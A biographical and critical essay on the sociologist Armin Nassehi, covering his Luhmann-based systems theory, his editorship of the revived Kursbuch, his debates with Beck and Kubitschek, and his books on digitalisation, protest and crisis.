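# Armin Nassehi: sociologist, systems theorist and editor of the Kursbuch

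## From Münster to the Munich chair, 1960–2011

Armin Nassehi (born 1960) is a German sociologist who has held a chair at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich since 1998. He works with the systems theory of Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), which describes modern society as separate spheres, such as politics, the economy and science, none of which can direct the others. Readers outside sociology know him mainly for applying that idea to current disputes in books, interviews and the magazine Kursbuch, which he has edited since 2012. *Top of the Table 2025* (Table.Media, 2025) calls him a sought-after voice and mentions his contributions on compulsory military service and Donald Trump.

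### Studies and first posts

Born in Tübingen, Nassehi grew up in Munich, Landshut, Tehran and Gelsenkirchen, where he finished school in 1979. According to the curriculum vitae published by LMU Munich, he then studied education science, philosophy and sociology until 1985 in Münster and Hagen, the seat of a distance-learning university. He held a scholarship at Münster from 1986 and a research post there from 1988 to 1994. He completed his doctorate in sociology in 1992 and his habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship, in 1994. He then taught at Münster as a senior assistant for three more years. In 1997 and 1998 he stood in for absent chair holders at Munich and Münster, and in 1998 he took over the Munich chair for general sociology and the theory of society.

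Neither this CV nor the German Ethics Council's profile *Armin Nassehi* gives a title for the habilitation thesis. The doctoral thesis is easy to identify, because Nassehi published it as a book and wrote about it again fifteen years later. In it, he takes Luhmann's theory for granted at almost every step.

### Luhmann's systems theory

Luhmann earned his own doctorate and habilitation at Münster in 1966, but he taught at Bielefeld, and Nassehi did not belong to his circle. Luhmann's systems theory is central to Nassehi's work, but the two men met only twice, according to Unfried's (2015) profile of Nassehi in the Berlin newspaper taz. Nassehi seems to have learned the theory by reading and by arguing about it in seminars.

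Luhmann saw society as made up of communication rather than human beings. Communication happens when somebody conveys something and somebody else understands that they have conveyed it, which makes a reply or a further message possible. A thought that nobody expresses has no social effect of its own. For Luhmann, minds and society are therefore different kinds of system. Neither can exist without the other, but no mind can put a thought directly into another. He borrowed the word autopoiesis (self-production) from biology to describe systems that make their own elements out of their own elements. Court rulings, for example, refer to earlier rulings and give rise to later ones, and payments make further payments possible.

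Societies can order communication in several ways. Some consist of units of the same kind, such as clans or villages. Others have ranks, with a nobility at the top, and a person's rank settles most of what he or she may do. Modern society, in Luhmann's account, is divided mainly by task. Law deals with what is legal, science with what is true, the economy with payments, and politics with power and binding decisions. Luhmann called these parts function systems and the arrangement functional differentiation. Differences in rank and wealth remain, but being rich does not make a person's scientific claims true.

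For example, suppose a rural district wants to close a small hospital. The doctors, managers and politicians involved may all have their facts right, but they focus on different questions. Doctors ask whether patients would do better in a larger clinic, whose surgeons perform the same operation every week, and how many more minutes the ambulance would take. Managers compare income with costs and find too few cases to pay for a night shift. A member of the state parliament has to consider voters who want to keep their hospital whatever its results.

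Suppose the health minister promises that the hospital will stay open. This works as a political decision and may save a seat. In the hospital's accounts, however, it is a deficit that somebody has to cover, and on the ward it does not bring back surgeons who have already left. The minister can add a subsidy, but managers and doctors will respond by their own criteria, perhaps by performing more of the subsidised operations, and the ministry will have a new problem to regulate. In this theory, governments can do a great deal through taxes, bans and spending, but they cannot decide what effects their measures will have in other systems. No other system is better placed to do so, since each sees the whole from somewhere inside it. Unfried illustrates the point with harsher cases, among them a ban on child labour that takes away a family's means of survival.

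### The thesis on time

Georg Weber and Rolf Eickelpasch supervised the thesis, which Nassehi submitted to the Münster faculty in 1991 and published in 1993 as *Die Zeit der Gesellschaft* ("The Time of Society"). For the new edition, Nassehi (2008) left the text almost unchanged and added an essay that sets out its two main claims.

The first concerns what social time is. Nassehi discusses the philosophers of time from Aristotle and Augustine to Edmund Husserl, who had described how consciousness retains the moment just past and anticipates the next. He then turns to Alfred Schütz and George Herbert Mead, who asked how people come to share a time. Nassehi argues that social time arises from communication and is not, as one might assume, the overlap or sum of many private times. A communicative act is an event that is gone as soon as it has happened, and social life continues only if another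 follows. This succession produces its own before and after, which belongs to none of the participants. Drawing on Luhmann, he applies Husserl's model, in which time arises from one operation following another, to communication instead of consciousness.

His second claim is that if the function systems of modern society reproduce themselves separately, they also have separate rhythms and time horizons. A government plans to the next election, a company to the next quarter, and a court to the end of a trial that may last years. These systems exist at the same time but don't share a rhythm or horizon, so the typical difficulty of modern life becomes synchronising them. Nassehi argues that clock time, though the same hours are used worldwide, allows the different horizons to stay separate, because people can agree to meet at three o'clock without agreeing on anything else about the past or the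 future.

In the 2008 essay he tested this against the work of Hartmut Rosa, who had argued in *Beschleunigung* ("Acceleration", 2005) that modernity speeds up technology, social change and the pace of life. Nassehi accepts the observation but explains it as a consequence of the growing number of time regimes. More regimes require more synchronising, which crowds more events into a given period, and people experience this as acceleration. He also suspects that Rosa's diagnosis owes some of its success to how easily people recognise it in their own diaries. He may be right, but this is also a real advantage of Rosa's account, as Nassehi concedes. Readers can check a feeling of haste against experience far more easily than a claim about the horizons of systems.

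### Putting the theory to work

Nassehi began applying functional differentiation to political material before he finished his thesis. In *Zum Funktionswandel von Ethnizität im Prozeß gesellschaftlicher Modernisierung* (1990), he starts from the fact that ethnic and national conflicts, in the Soviet Union for instance, had persisted beyond the age of nationalism, and asks how the function of ethnicity changes as societies modernise. He and his Münster colleague Georg Kneer wrote a textbook, *Niklas Luhmanns Theorie sozialer Systeme*, which leads beginners from general systems theory through communication and observation to the theory of society. Much later, he and Jahraus were among the six Munich editors of the *Luhmann-Handbuch*, a reference work on Luhmann's life, work and influence.

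Nassehi's work in these years went beyond theory. The three-volume *Die Deportation von Siebenbürger Sachsen in die Sowjetunion* (Weber, Weber-Schlenther, Nassehi and colleagues, 1995) reconstructs how the Soviet Union deported members of Transylvania's German-speaking minority between 1945 and 1949. Weber, who led the project, wanted to convey what the deported had suffered while also accounting for the historical context and the complicated relations among everyone involved. Nassehi also contributed to *Sterben und Tod* (1992), a volume from a Dortmund symposium on how to organise care for the dying, a subject he has returned to throughout his career.

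A paper from the end of the Münster period, *Inklusion oder Integration* (Nassehi 1997), shows most clearly what he wanted from Luhmann. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons had held that every society must solve four problems: adapting to its surroundings, attaining goals, integrating its parts and preserving its cultural patterns. Nassehi objects that sociologists still treat the third, integration, as a condition that must hold before any society can exist. Whoever thinks so will see disintegration everywhere, and he cites the Bielefeld group around Wilhelm Heitmeyer as the most visible example. Inclusion is Luhmann's term for the way different systems involve people in different roles, such as patient, taxpayer or plaintiff, and never as whole people. If modern society has always worked like this, the absence of an overall bond is its normal state and cannot by itself explain a crisis.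 Nassehi's objection is to the standard by which Heitmeyer judged society, and it does not show that the troubles Heitmeyer described were imaginary.

### Munich and Ulrich Beck

When Nassehi arrived in Munich, its best-known sociologist was Ulrich Beck (1944–2015), famous for his idea that modern societies increasingly struggle with risks they create themselves. The two had nearly met in Münster, where Beck took up his first professorship in the same semester that Nassehi began his studies. They got to know each other's thinking through the journal *Soziale Welt*, which Beck had edited for decades and which Nassehi joined as an editor. As they read manuscripts together, they argued about what sociology was for. In *Der „Viel-Positionen-Bezug“ der Soziologie*, his 2015 obituary of Beck in the journal, Nassehi calls him a role model for his ability to offer society visible descriptions of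 itself, but devotes most of the text to their differences.

Nassehi and Beck disagreed about functional differentiation. In 1993 Beck had written that questions of coordination, networking and synthesis were replacing questions of differentiation, and that differentiation was itself becoming a social problem. Nassehi agreed that it was becoming a problem, but thought the rest confused a theory with a political programme, as though a society had once chosen differentiation and could now switch to coordination. He argued that only things that are already distinct need coordinating. He also thought Beck's own observations made better sense in Luhmann's terms. Beck had noticed, for example, that companies operate easily across borders while governments remain tied to national publics. Nassehi attributed this to their different conditions of success, since a company needs paying customers, wherever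 they live, and a government needs voters at home.

Beck replied that differentiation theory suited only societies organised as nation states, and he thought Nassehi used estranging descriptions to make himself immune to criticism. According to Nassehi, Beck mostly put their differences down to misunderstanding. This account is Nassehi's, written after Beck's death, though he is open about its being one-sided and says he does not want to be proved right after the fact. Nassehi has the better case on the narrow point, because coordination without difference makes no sense. But Beck could have granted this and still asked how much coordination might improve, which a definition does not settle.

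*Der soziologische Diskurs der Moderne* ("The Sociological Discourse of Modernity", 2006) came out of these conversations. In it, Nassehi distinguished two traditions in the history of sociology. Sociologists in the first picture society as an arena where groups and forces confront each other before a common public and have to reach some settlement. This picture arose together with the nation state and its public sphere, and it suits political speech. Sociologists in the second ask how order comes about at all, step by step, among people who can act only under the conditions they happen to be in. Nassehi saw few connections between the two traditions and placed Beck in the first.

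### A society of presents

Nassehi calls his own version of the second tradition *Gesellschaft der Gegenwarten* ("Society of Presents"), which is also the title of a book that Suhrkamp published in 2011 as the second volume of his studies on the theory of modern society. The idea grows out of the thesis on time. If communication consists of events that vanish, everything social happens in some present, and there are many presents at once. People in each present have only the means available there. They cannot step outside it to consult society as a whole, and their plans will reach other people later, in another present and under other pressures.

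He studied this in hospitals. With Irmhild Saake and Katharina Mayr, he had published an article in 2008 on healthcare ethics committees, about where and how people speak ethically in a society of presents. Such a committee might discuss whether to continue a patient's treatment. A doctor, a nurse, a chaplain and a lawyer have an hour to find wording they can all accept. That afternoon, their recommendation reaches a frightened family and a ward shift that is one nurse short. It may fit the situation there badly even if everyone involved is competent and honest. A profile by the Maxim Gorki Theater in Berlin describes the research as a study of how decisions come about in complex situations and how perspectives from the economy, politics, science, media and culture collide.

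Here Nassehi moves slightly away from Luhmann. In 2008 he described the work as extending systems theory with practice theory, which starts from what people do and what constrains them. Its best-known representative is Pierre Bourdieu, from whom Nassehi takes the idea that better insight alone does not free people from the practices they are caught up in. Luhmann had placed human beings outside society, in its environment, and wrote mostly about the largest systems. Nassehi often writes about a single meeting or a bedside conversation, and pays more attention to the person who has to act there. The main structure of his theory remains Luhmann's, and he wrote that in principle he had nothing to retract from the two claims in his thesis.

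### Toward a wider public

At LMU he was managing director of the Institute of Sociology from 1999 to 2003, then of the department that combined sociology with communication studies until 2007. For the last two of those years he was also vice dean of the social science faculty. He directed the institute again from 2014 to 2016. He also brought sociology to the public through the Münchner Theoriegespräche ("Munich Theory Talks"), which Green European Journal's profile *Armin Nassehi* describes as an annual lecture series.

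His first book for general readers, *Mit dem Taxi durch die Gesellschaft: Soziologische Storys* ("By Taxi through Society: Sociological Stories"), appeared in February 2010 from Murmann, a business and general-interest publisher in Hamburg. The financial crisis was then in its third year. *Die Krise als Normalfall* (2010), LMU Munich's press release for the book, quotes Nassehi as responding to the topic with "Which crisis?" and explaining that it hardly mattered. He offers no remedy and looks for no culprits. He argues that differences of perspective are built into modern society and that talking does not simply remove them, so a state of emergency is close to normal.

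The stories show people in ordinary conflicts, at work or in charge of something, who talk past one another because each speaks from a different position. Nassehi says that very often all of them are right in their own context. He concludes that professionals can no longer rely only on knowing their own field, and that a good doctor or manager must also actively consider what other people know and need. A friend of his who practises palliative medicine had come to a similar view. Caring for the dying had forced the friend to deal with legal, pastoral and ethical issues as well as medical ones, and to question established responsibilities. He told Nassehi that this was why he talked to sociologists at all.

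Nassehi calls the attitude he recommends "decidedly liberal", though not in a party sense. He means that people should learn to put themselves in other positions and understand why the world looks different from there. This is persuasive as advice on how to listen, and the palliative ward is a good example because everyone there has a patient in common. The advice helps less when a decision has to go against somebody. The minister with the rural hospital may come to understand the surgeons, the managers and the voters, but will still have to decide whether to close it.

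## The Kursbuch and "Die letzte Stunde der Wahrheit", from 2012

In 2012, two years after publishing the taxi stories, Murmann made Nassehi editor of the Kursbuch, a quarterly of essays whose name means "railway timetable". The poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger founded it in 1965 with Karl Markus Michel, an editor at the publishing house Suhrkamp. It was a leading theory magazine of the West German left around 1968, but it had not appeared for four years when Nassehi took over.

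### The magazine before Nassehi

Enzensberger took the idea from the *Revue Internationale*, a joint magazine he had planned in the early 1960s with a group of French, Italian and German writers. It was to have the same contents in three languages. Marmulla, in *Hans Magnus Enzensberger und das „Kursbuch“*, traces the plan to 1960, when the French state punished intellectuals who had signed a manifesto against the Algerian War. The French and Italian members wanted to write some of the texts collectively and print them unsigned. The Germans refused, and the project failed after almost three years of debate. Enzensberger then succeeded in Germany because Siegfried Unseld, the head of Suhrkamp, wanted a magazine for his own publishing house.

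The first issue of the Kursbuch appeared in June 1965. Enzensberger and Michel tried to print as many different positions on a subject as they could find. Issue 13, on students and power, carried reports from Spain, Poland, Brazil and elsewhere, and a list of addresses so that student groups could contact one another. In issue 11 the playwright Peter Weiss used an obituary of Che Guevara to argue that the working class would make the revolution. Enzensberger replied that the system had long since absorbed the workers and that only young intellectuals could get protest moving.

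Issue 15 became notorious because many readers thought Enzensberger had declared literature dead in it. Marmulla considers this a misreading and points out that the same issue contained poems by Ingeborg Bachmann. Enzensberger made the narrower claim that he could no longer name an essential social function for literary works of art, and he thought writers would do better to teach their readers to understand politics.

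Lampe's *Marxistische Theorie(n)?* (2019) collects scholars' verdicts on the magazine and shows that they agree on its importance for the student movement. There is less agreement on how many people bought it. Unfried gives a peak of 20,000 copies in 1970, while a polemic in the Marxist magazine MSZ puts the first printing at more than 50,000 soon after the launch. The two figures may not conflict, since not every printed copy is sold, but the lower one comes from the less partisan writer.

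Enzensberger's magazine left Suhrkamp in 1970 and then had several publishers, including Rotbuch and Rowohlt. The last, Zeit Verlag, closed it in June 2008 because it was unprofitable.

### The revival

The publishers Sven Murmann and Peter Felixberger revived the Kursbuch with Nassehi as editor, which according to Marmulla surprised many people. They kept the old numbering, so the first new issue was Kursbuch 170 (2012), *Krisen lieben* ("Loving Crises"). The title takes up the taxi book's argument that crisis is close to normal. Felixberger later became co-editor. Unfried dates this to 2015, but the catalogue of the magazine's book imprint, kursbuch.edition (2018), lists him as co-editor from issue 179, which at four issues a year must have appeared in 2014.

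In the same catalogue, the editors explain that Enzensberger had raised subjects missing from public debate, while they face a thicket of subjects and want to cut paths through it and make unexpected connections. They say they are less interested in the great differences than in "what makes a difference". The phrase comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's definition of information as a difference that makes a difference, which Luhmann liked to quote.

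In the early Kursbuch there was little doubt about who was on the right side. Fidel Castro wrote for it, and one essay was titled "The Avant-garde of Students in the International Class Struggle". Nassehi's issues have titles such as *Rechte Linke* ("Right-Wing Leftists"), *Ist Moral gut?* ("Is Morality Good?") and *Nicht wissen* ("Not Knowing"). For the fiftieth anniversary in 2015, he and Felixberger called issue 182 *Das Kursbuch. Wozu?* ("The Kursbuch: What For?"). According to Unfried, they answered that the magazine should have a feel for its topics and not commit itself in advance to "the right thing". In the same issue, Hannelore Schlaffer described how the collapse of socialism after 1989 had discredited the left-wing theorists of the post-war decades, who had failed to see that everyone was pushing into capitalism and nobody out of it. The places where these theorists published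 also lost value.

Nassehi told Unfried that long texts on paper belong to the nineteenth century rather than the twentieth. He admires the old Kursbuch for bringing theory into everyday life, where people argued about it in the kitchens of shared flats and applied it to sex, music and shopping. Unfried thinks this is over and that television satirists such as Jan Böhmermann now shape opinion more than any intellectual does. The old Kursbuch also had a movement to write for, and Marmulla notes that its writers lost their ally outside literature when that movement fell apart. Nassehi's Kursbuch has never had such an ally and is unlikely to attract one, because its editors distrust ready answers.

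Issue 183, *Wohin flüchten?* ("Where to Flee?"), came out at the height of the refugee crisis in September 2015, and Nassehi's own contribution is a good example of what he wants from the magazine. He asks why some Germans hated refugees who came mainly for economic reasons, and why they got so angry about pocket money and mobile phones. He argues that these people think of state benefits as earned by working, so newcomers who receive them without having worked in Germany seem unfairly privileged. This explanation makes the anger understandable without excusing it. If it is right, letting refugees work early might reduce the anger. It explains less well why people also resent foreigners who have had jobs for years.

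The magazine has since moved from Murmann's commercial publishing house to a non-profit company, the Kursbuch Kulturstiftung in Hamburg. The imprint of issue 208, Kursbuch (2021), lists Murmann as publisher and Felixberger as legally responsible for the content. A single issue cost 16 euros by then, down from 19 in 2018. Nassehi and Felixberger also conduct interviews together for the magazine. The audiobook service Storytel carries their conversations with the sociologist Natan Sznaider and with Jürgen Kaube of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, along with Kursbuch essays on enemies and on the idea of a compromise peace in Ukraine.

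The book imprint has also published books by Nassehi. He wrote *Deutschland. Ein Drehbuch* ("Germany: A Screenplay") with Felixberger. In *Gab es 1968?* ("Did 1968 Happen?"), published for the fiftieth anniversary of the protests, he looks for the traces the year has left.

### Why left and right miss society

In *Die letzte Stunde der Wahrheit* ("The Last Hour of Truth", Nassehi 2015), Nassehi explains why he distrusts ready answers. According to its subtitle, right and left are no longer alternatives and society needs a completely different description. His argument has four steps. The first is Luhmann's functional differentiation, which implies that a measure can be sensible in one system and wrong in another.

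Unfried passes on Nassehi's example of Greece, which was in the news every day when the book came out. The Greek government was negotiating with its creditors, and many people expected the country to leave the euro. Nassehi said that leaving might be a social catastrophe and still make some economic sense. With its own currency, Greece could have devalued, which would have made its exports and hotels cheaper for foreigners. It would also have made imported medicine and fuel more expensive and reduced the value of savings. Ministers had to consider what voters would accept, and lawyers knew that the European treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro without leaving the EU. An economist who said that an exit could work did not contradict a doctor who feared for her patients. More facts would not have settled which of them should prevail, and nobody had authority over both. Nassehi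 makes a similar point about left-wing governments in Latin America, whose reliance on oil revenue was socially progressive but ecologically disastrous.

In the second step, Nassehi argues that left and right both play down this complexity. People on the right look for homogeneity, whether of race, nation or religion, and treat society as one body that foreigners disturb. Critics of capitalism on the left reduce society to its economy and imagine that somebody could rebuild it. Nassehi objects that neither side describes the society it wants to change. He does not regard the two as morally equal, and says that nothing can justify the right normatively. He also does not deny that origin and property shape people's lives.

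In Heimann's version, set out in *Politische Ansichten und soziologische Theorieschulen*, Nassehi sees right-wing, neoliberal and left-wing thinking as three protests against complexity. Each has its own "contingency formula", Luhmann's term, which here means a pattern that promises to solve any problem. The right-wing formula is to keep one's own group pure. Neoliberals want the state to stop intervening and to give up its hold on public goods. The left wants to regulate the points where a dynamic economy meets political control. The left-wing formula fits the charge of protesting against complexity poorly, because anyone who wants to regulate the contact between the economy and politics has already accepted that the two are different, and is doing something close to what Nassehi recommends.

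The third step is that if society has no centre, a demand on society as a whole has no recipient. Nassehi says that criticism of capitalism goes to an address "where nobody reads the post". He compares the belief in a centre to the belief in a central computer, and contrasts this with distributed intelligence, in which many separate units each process what they can. On this view, no coalition, ideology or morality, however good, could steer all the systems or even coordinate them.

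This argument is convincing against people who want to abolish "the system" and cannot say who should do it. Most left-wing politics is more modest. A party that wants a higher inheritance tax takes its demand to parliament, which can pass a law. Systems theory gives good reasons to expect that the rich and their tax advisers will respond in ways lawmakers did not intend, but that doesn't make the tax pointless or mean that parties for and against it offer voters no alternative. Nassehi shows that left and right are poor descriptions of society, but they can still be real choices within politics, so the subtitle is stronger than his argument supports.

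### The critic as translator

In the fourth step, Nassehi argues that if nobody can speak for the whole, critics can still translate. By this he means putting one system's concerns into terms that another can work with, although the two will never share a viewpoint. Unfried sums this up as translation instead of integration. Nassehi had rejected integration as a standard in his 1997 paper, and here he describes what people can do instead.

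In the Greek case, a translator might work out what the hospitals' imported medicine costs in a month and propose that the creditors exempt this sum from the cuts, rather than try to convince the finance ministers that patients matter more than debt. The ministers could then act on the doctor's fear as an item in a budget, although the figure would not convey what it is like to be ill and afraid.

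Nassehi concludes that intellectuals should stop designing ideal worlds on a blank sheet of paper, and that whoever wants criticism to achieve anything has to think about the resources that actually exist. He told Unfried that today's intellectual has to be something of a cybernetician, a person who understands how a system responds to signals and works with these responses. Unfried remarks that this sort of sentence makes some readers cheer and others feel sick.

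Nassehi's model of criticism as translation is closer to the old Kursbuch than it sounds. In a 1962 essay that Marmulla considers fundamental to the magazine, Enzensberger wrote about the "consciousness industry", meaning the media and everything else that forms people's opinions. He thought it useless to reject this industry from outside and told intellectuals to join in its dangerous game. But he wanted to use it to change society, and was confident that he knew in which direction. Nassehi keeps the advice to take part but leaves open how society should change, which is the weak point of his model. A good translator helps people who already want to deal with each other. If the creditors see no reason to care about Greek hospitals, somebody has to put pressure on them first, which takes voters or a movement, and probably a conviction about who is in the right.

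The media theorist Norbert Bolz, who also draws on Luhmann, made a different criticism in a review, dismissing the book as "Luhmann Light" and "sociopoetry". Nassehi called the review an impertinence and wrote to tell Bolz so. He told Unfried that the book was itself meant as a translation of sociology for people who do not know the finer branches of systems theory, and that it would be silly to describe the complexity of everything in too complex a way. He also rejected the charge on substance, insisting that elites today need the ability to think about different things in relation to one another. The first defence is a good one, since a popular book should be lighter than Luhmann. But Nassehi's idea of "translation" also has to include empathy, interest and the willingness to live side by side. These are virtues of persons, and Luhmann's systems, which consist of communication, do not have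 them. Nassehi would need to explain how a person's empathy affects a budget or a court ruling.

Soziopolis, an online sociology magazine, also reviewed the book, under the title *Die letzte Stunde der Wahrheit* (2016). The first edition had 344 pages, including the bibliography. The later edition now in the shops, from kursbuch.edition, has 180.

### The letters to Götz Kubitschek

The most controversial part of the book is an exchange of letters between Nassehi and Götz Kubitschek, a leading figure of the German New Right. Kubitschek runs the publishing house Antaios and edits the journal *Sezession*. In 2000 he helped found the Institut für Staatspolitik, a think tank for the movement. In 2015, the year the letters appeared, he spoke at rallies of the anti-Islamic Pegida movement in Dresden and Leipzig.

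The two men disagree about what a society is. Kubitschek defines the German people ethnically, considers them the foundation of any German future, and believes that immigration destroys their substance. Nassehi regards starting from a homogeneous group as the mark of right-wing thinking, and holds that modern societies work without one. He nevertheless treated Kubitschek as somebody to argue with. He called him a right-wing intellectual and described Antaios as national-conservative.

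The historian Volker Weiß objected to both the label and the letters. In his view, "national-conservative" places Kubitschek near classical conservatism, though his circle is far removed from it. Weiß also thought that Kubitschek wanted respectable conversation partners to make himself socially acceptable, and that Nassehi had helped him. Later events in Magdeburg support this second point. The city's theatre invited Kubitschek to a panel discussion in January 2017, which would have been his first outside the far-right milieu. Politicians protested that this would make him respectable, the state's interior minister withdrew, and the theatre cancelled the event. An invitation from a known institution evidently conferred some respectability regardless of what anyone said on the podium, and so did a place in a professor's book.

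Nassehi told Unfried that evil is also in us and not only in the "evil baldies", which suggests why he thought the exchange worthwhile. If right-wing ideas appeal to ordinary people, it helps to know them in their most articulate form, and the letters let readers judge Kubitschek by his own words. This is a reasonable argument for reading him, but a weaker one for printing him as a correspondent. Nassehi's idea of translation does not strengthen it. He developed that idea for systems such as medicine and the economy, which have to coexist because neither can replace the other, whereas Kubitschek represents a political programme that a society can do without.

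## The books from "Muster" to "Kritik der großen Geste", 2019–2024

In *Die letzte Stunde der Wahrheit*, Nassehi argued that nobody can speak for modern society as a whole. His next major book, *Muster* ("Patterns"), is about how such a society learns about itself. In it, Nassehi (2019) asks which problem digitalisation solves, a question he believed nobody had put this way before. The four books that followed deal with protest, crisis, public language and climate policy. In all four, he objects to people who address "society" as if it were a person who could answer.

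### "Muster" and the search for patterns

Nassehi complains that most writers on digital technology take it for granted and trace its effects on jobs, privacy or the way people present themselves. He starts from the premise that a technology succeeds only if it suits the society in which it appears. Radio, for example, could catch on only where a central station could reach a large population, where there was enough to tell it, and where millions of people would buy a receiver. These conditions existed before radio had an audience. Nassehi wants to know what made modern society similarly ready for the computer. He argues that its inventors' intentions cannot explain its success, because they designed it for other purposes.

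His answer is the complexity of society and, above all, its regularity. Philipps (2020) explains the historical part of the argument in *Die Gesellschaft in digital erzeugten Daten verdoppelt*. In a society of ranks, people saw the same order from every position. Functional differentiation ended this shared view. People's behaviour stayed regular, but the regularities became hard to see.

Statisticians found patterns in society long before there were computers. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that French courts dealt with almost the same number of crimes every year, although the circumstances of each crime were different. Nassehi regards empirical social research as an early form of pattern recognition. He concludes that modern society "has always been digital" and that the computer is a late consequence of this. Digital technology, as he defines it, adds a copy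 of the world as data, which people can relate to other data and then apply to particular questions.

Suppose 2% of an online shop's 100,000 customers buy a tent in spring, but 15% of the 1,000 who bought both a head torch and a thermos flask the previous winter do. These 1,000 people have never met and do not think of themselves as a group. Asked about the torch, one would mention walking a dog before dawn and another a dark building site, neither of which has anything to do with tents. The pattern appears only when a computer compares all the purchases, and the shop can use it without knowing the reason for it.

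Next winter the shop will advertise tents to everyone who bought a torch and a flask. A political party could search the same purchases for likely voters, and a researcher could use them to study leisure. The same data can therefore be used in different function systems, each by its own criteria. In *Die Brutalität der Codes*, Lindemann (2020) responds to Nassehi's remark that modern individuals find it humiliating to be so predictable. She says that she does not take it personally, and that she gives the platforms as little data as possible because she knows how predictable she is.

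Nassehi also uses "digital" in a more technical sense. In Luhmann's theory, each function system sorts the world by a single pair of values, such as legal and illegal in law. Computers also work with two values, zero and one, and both systems produce great variety from a very simple base. Nassehi infers that a society built differently would have had no use for digital technology. The similarity seems too weak to support this conclusion. Lindemann points out that the values of law or science mean something to the people who use them, unlike zeros and ones. States that try hard to keep courts and companies under political control have also adopted computers eagerly.

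Computers also succeeded for the more everyday reason that they work. In the introduction, Nassehi remembers his student years with a Robotron 202, an East German electric typewriter so heavy that the returning carriage made the side table sway. Corrections stayed visible on the page. On a computer they vanished, and even an unfinished draft looked ready to print. When he bought a hard disk, he chose one megabyte over five because he could hardly imagine filling five in a lifetime. He argues that people who enjoy such conveniences will put up with others using the data they leave behind.

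Polity published Mirko Wittwar's English translation of the book in May 2024. The copyright page of Nassehi (2024), *Patterns*, confirms the year, and Wiley-VCH's catalogue entry *Patterns* gives the month. MCBW's *Prof. Dr. Armin Nassehi*, a speaker profile from a Munich design festival, instead gives 2023, the year Nassehi wrote the English preface.

### Who owns the patterns

According to Heilmann (2020), "Muster" attracted considerable attention from sociologists and the wider public and had a controversial reception. He credits Nassehi with giving a vague word a clear definition. Other reviewers asked what a definition by function leaves out.

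Lindemann's most serious objection comes from inside systems theory. In the 1960s Luhmann described basic rights as a barrier that stops any one system from taking over a whole person. A doctor knows about a patient's illness, a bank about her debts and a party about her convictions. As long as this knowledge stays in separate places, a high position in business does not automatically bring political power or success in court. Google and Facebook collect traces from all these areas and can combine them. Lindemann and others had therefore argued, years before "Muster", that data technology undermines functional differentiation, the structure from which Nassehi derives it. She is puzzled that a book drawing on so much reading leaves this work out. She also criticises the absence of organisations, since only large companies and state bodies such as intelligence services can build the necessary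 infrastructure, and Nassehi is one of the few theorists of society who have studied organisations.

Philipps treats ownership as a practical problem. Platforms own most of the digital data that Nassehi presents as a great opportunity for sociology, and they give researchers limited access, if any. In the tent example, the sociologist would not know the pattern that the shop knows. Researchers also cannot decide beforehand what a platform records, so they have to work out afterwards which traces match the behaviour they want to study.

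Nassehi anticipated part of this. In the introduction to *Patterns* he calls it undisputed that capital concentrates along with data, and he expects new concentrations of power. But he agrees with the French sociologist Dominique Cardon that critics who start from economic interests miss the new way of thinking that algorithms bring. Nassehi sees surveillance and market power as consequences, and he wants to explain what made them possible.

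Keeping the two questions apart is sensible, because knowing who profits from a technology does not explain why it fits into so many areas of life. But Lindemann's point still holds, because if the consequences damage the structure that produced them, a theory of digital society has to include them. Ownership also affects which patterns people look for. The shop will search its data for people who might buy a tent, but has much less reason to search for customers who are falling into debt.

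Nassehi's use of "solution" makes his theory harder to test than he admits. He means only that things can carry on, so any technology that lasts has by definition solved some problem, even if its owners pushed it on everyone else.

### Learning machines

One chapter of "Muster" deals with learning technology, meaning programs that adjust themselves to data. Nassehi asks whether they are "abductive machines". Abduction is the step from an observation to a guess that would explain it, as when a doctor sees a rash and suspects measles. Nassehi also discusses whether machines can experience and act. Luhmann distinguished experience from action by where people locate the cause of an event. They treat it as someone's action if they attribute it to that person, and as that person's experience if they attribute it to the outside world. On this view, whether a machine acts depends on how others treat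 its results, and examining its internal workings would not answer the question.

Nassehi finished the manuscript of "Muster" in April 2019, several years before programs that generate text and images came into everyday use. He was already criticising scholars for adopting the term "artificial intelligence" without examining it, and he was certain that the debate about it would change how people understand their own intelligence. In April 2024, in London Speaker Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence, Society and Ethics*, he called AI "as ambivalent as any technology". The remark fits his theory, in which a technology's effects depend on who uses it and by which criteria, but it commits him to very little because it applies to every technology. "Muster" contains no programme for regulating AI. Nassehi writes that he did not intend the book to give instructions for action, and none of the seven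 headings in the chapter on learning machines concerns their dangers or the rules they might need.

### Protest and "Unbehagen"

In *Das große Nein* ("The Big No", 2020), a short book from kursbuch.edition, Nassehi applies his theory to protest. According to Tribukait's summary in *Die Unerreichbarkeit der Gesellschaft* ("The Unreachability of Society"), he argues that protest movements must fail on their own terms and can succeed only because of this. For example, a climate movement may demand that society stop burning coal, but parliament can respond only with a law, with deadlines and compensation. To the protesters this looks like betrayal, though it may be the most that any protest can achieve. Nassehi compares the climate protests with Pegida, the French yellow vests, the students of 1968 and the demonstrations against the G20 summit in Hamburg. Their common form helps him explain why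 such different movements disappoint their own members, but it doesn't help decide which of them had a good cause.

*Unbehagen* ("Unease", 2021) is about societies that know what threatens them and have the means to respond, but still do not act as one. Its main cases are the climate crisis and the pandemic. *Discomfort*, C.H.Beck's English summary of the book, attributes this failure to the separate logics of politics, business, families and science, a reason familiar from the earlier books, and also to conflicts within each of them. Nassehi concludes that any attempt to unite all forces against a crisis will fail, and that calls for more solidarity sound good but rest on an illusion.

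When a school closes during a pandemic, for example, epidemiologists expect fewer infections, but if parents who are nurses have to look after their children, the hospital loses staff just when it needs them. An appeal to stand together would not settle whether a minister should open a classroom for the nurses' children.

At the end of the book, Nassehi advises overcoming the almost exclusive concentration on the "social dimension". The term comes from Luhmann, who distinguished what an issue is about, when it arises and who agrees or disagrees over it. Nassehi thinks public debate focuses too much on the last. In the case of the school, he would presumably favour work on ventilation, tests and emergency childcare over another appeal to the public.

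Friedrich (2021), in *Warum wir zu wenig tun* ("Why We Do Too Little"), doubts that the book's central puzzle exists. He asks whether anybody really knows what to do. Everyone can agree that carbon emissions must fall without agreeing on whether to replace petrol engines with electric ones or to travel less. He argues that a government's climate policy would not have been "the right thing" if it caused the supply of electricity or food to break down. He also thought people might soon judge that their society had come through the pandemic fairly well. He finds Nassehi's advice too theoretical.

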